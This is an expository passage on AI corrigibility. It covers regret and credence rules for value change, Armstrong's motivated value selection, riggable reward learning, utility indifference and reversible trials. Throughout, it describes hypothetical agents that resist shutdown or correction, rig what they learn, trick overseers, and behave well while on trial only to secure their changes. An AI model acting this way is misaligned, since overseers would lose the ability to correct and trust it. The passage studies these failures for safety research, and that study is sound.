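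Mutual gain usually permits the same changes as original gain, because regret to the successor is never negative. One exception is the chess agent's constant function, by which nothing can be a gain. Mutual gain needs no common scale, but without one it can't make allowance for a trivial loss. With u0 = (1, 0.999, 0), it would rule out a change that loses 0.001 by u0 and gains 1 by u1.

Minimax regret applies Savage's rule with rival utility functions in place of states of the world. Measured by u0 and u1, the regrets are 0 and 1 for A, 0.1 and 0 for B, and 1 and 0.1 for C. B has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. An agent that can randomise does slightly better by choosing A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, which makes both regrets 0.091. The rule assumes that the two utility scales are comparable and that both functions should count. It would still select B if a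 software bug had produced u1. An agent that reapplied the rule after each change would also move from u1 to u2, and so bring about C.

The credence rule uses both regrets. If the old values are right, a faultless agent loses its own regret by changing. If the new values are right, the change gains the successor's regret. The agent should therefore accept if

c × regret to the successor > (1 − c) × regret to the original.

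For the change to u1, this gives c > 0.1/1.1 = 1/11. A large regret to the successor makes the change harder to undo, but here it is also a reason to make the change, because refusing would be a serious mistake if u1 were right.

Armstrong (2015) gives a general version of this rule in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. For each possible world, the agent sums P(u is correct in that world) × u(world) over all the candidate functions, then averages these sums over worlds. This requires the functions to share a common scale. If one unit of u1 is worth a tenth of a unit of u0, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/2, and if it is worth ten units, the threshold falls to 1/101. The rule also assumes that values can be right or wrong.

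Even with a common scale, the rule supports choosing B more clearly than it supports adopting u1. Suppose the agent gives u1 a probability of 0.1. The weighted utilities of A, B and C are then 0.90, 0.91 and 0.09, so B is narrowly the best. But the agent can choose B while remaining uncertain about u1. If it adopts u1 completely and B later becomes unavailable, it will choose C over A, although before the change it rated A ten times as highly as C.

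Uncertainty about values also doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its designers made a mistake in specifying how it should find out what is right, and its uncertainty doesn't cover that mistake.

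### Agents that influence which values they learn

The credence rule can also go wrong if the agent can influence its own credences. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as one unit under the relevant function. Before choosing, it can ask which purpose is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

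An agent that judges its future choices by its present half-and-half values refuses to learn, as realistic agents do, because asking is worth 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5. Armstrong's rule judges each future by the values that are right in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

However, suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth only 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences officially stay at one half and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask, and might have given something up to do so.

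Armstrong's remedy, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics", requires that whatever the agent does, its expected future credence in each utility function equals its present credence. The agent can still learn, because the answer to a question may move its credence from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, as long as it considers both equally likely. But if the agent can predict the answer, it must already have adopted that answer.

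This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before acting. It expects a utility of 1.5. If it learned that the right purpose was the harder one, it would expect only 1, so it would avoid finding this out, even though its average credence in each purpose would stay at one half. The condition must therefore hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong says it is unclear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

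In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. Suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1 under either goal. The child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking her is worse by both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, the best policy would accept a sure loss of this kind under some relabelling of the reward functions.

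In a small grid-world version of the example, the learning agent avoided its parents and went straight for the banker's money when both would have said "doctor". It scored 4.9 by its own mixed values but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, compared with 0.9 for an agent that couldn't influence what it learned.

A process can leave the expected goal unchanged and still be open to manipulation. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The agent is still equally likely to want white or black to win, but it will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

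To prevent both problems, the right goal must depend only on facts the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the function that someone will write in an hour can write its own. It can't do this if told to maximise the function that someone wrote an hour ago, or the one people would have written if they had never turned it on. But designers must then settle a great deal in advance, since a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

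### Utility indifference

Under utility indifference, people can change a running agent, and the agent's utility function gives it no reason to interfere. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI system wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if the system turns against humanity. The system would normally try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes adding a constant to the system's utility in worlds where the explosives go off, so that on average it values those worlds as highly as otherwise identical worlds where the explosives don't go off.

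The same idea works for a change of values. Measured by u0, adopting u1 loses 0.1. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 for the change, both outcomes are worth 1 and it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. The compensating term therefore equals the original agent's regret. With a bonus of only 0.05, the agent would give up as much as 0.05 to prevent the change, and with a bonus of 0.2, it would give up as much as 0.1 to cause it. Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for a shutdown button. They warn that an agent with too large a bonus might deliberately do harm so that people would press the button.

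The bonus must also change with the circumstances. If B becomes unavailable, the regret rises from 0.1 to 1, and so must the bonus. In Armstrong's later version, the agent changes functions and receives the correction at the same time:

New utility = u1 − E(u1 if the change happens) + E(u0 if it doesn't).

In the example, both expectations are 1, so the correction is 0. If u1's values were ten times as large, the correction would be −9. The agent acts only on u0 before the change and only on u1 afterwards. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves a corresponding result for agents that act over many steps. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses a similar correction for an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. Without the correction, the agent would have a reason to trick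 people into uploading a function with infinite rewards.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference entry, lists three requirements for an agent with a switch between two utility functions. The agent should want to preserve the switch, and should not want to prevent or cause its use. Indifference fails to make the agent preserve the switch, because the correction compensates the agent for anything it would lose if someone used a broken switch. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for construction machinery and wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

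The correction is equally vulnerable because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest making it more stable by cancelling slightly less than all of the expected new reward. A poorly chosen correction can be even worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which concerns systems that learn what people want by interacting with them, examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect after reaching the state where people can press the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent with no button.

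Indifference also doesn't always stop the agent from causing the change. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives it the same value if the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. The clumsy agent with u0 could do the same by arranging to adopt u1 whenever it was about to get C. It would then value its prospects at 1 instead of 0.7, even though its chance of getting A hadn't improved. Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactual reasoning might fix this.

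Armstrong concedes that the agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. An agent that knew it was about to adopt u1 would destroy B for a gain of 0.001 in u0, as long as A remained available until the change. Because the agent is indifferent to the change, it won't judge whether the change is good, which leaves that decision to whoever controls the switch.

### Reversible trials

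An agent that is unsure about a change could try it for a limited time. Suppose a successor with u1 has an 80% chance of bringing about B and a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that makes it bring about C. By u0, a permanent change is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, barely more than the clumsy original's 0.7. But if a fault would show after a tenth of the available time, and the original would then take over again, a trial is worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.85.

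This calculation assumes that the successor will allow the reversal. Even a faulty successor that produces C scores 0.9 by u1, compared with 0.27 for the clumsy original, so it has a strong reason to resist. If it blocks the reversal half the time, the trial is worth about 0.78. The change to u2 has the opposite problem, because a faultless original loses 1 for as long as the trial lasts, but the successor would give up only 0.1 to avoid going back.

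A compensating term could remove the successor's reason to resist. If the original were faultless, the term would have to be worth 1 on u1's scale. As a share of range, that is ten times what the original needed for the change in the other direction. But the successor would have no reason to preserve the term when it next modified itself. It is safer for the original to stay in control and test the successor as a separate copy with limited powers, or for someone else to control the switch.

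Trials are better at revealing ability than at settling which values are right. The agent can learn whether the successor brings about B, and whether B has side effects that matter under u0. But watching an agent with u1 enjoy B doesn't show that u1 is right. If the successor knows it is on trial, its good behaviour is weak evidence, because it has a reason to do whatever will persuade the original to make the change permanent.
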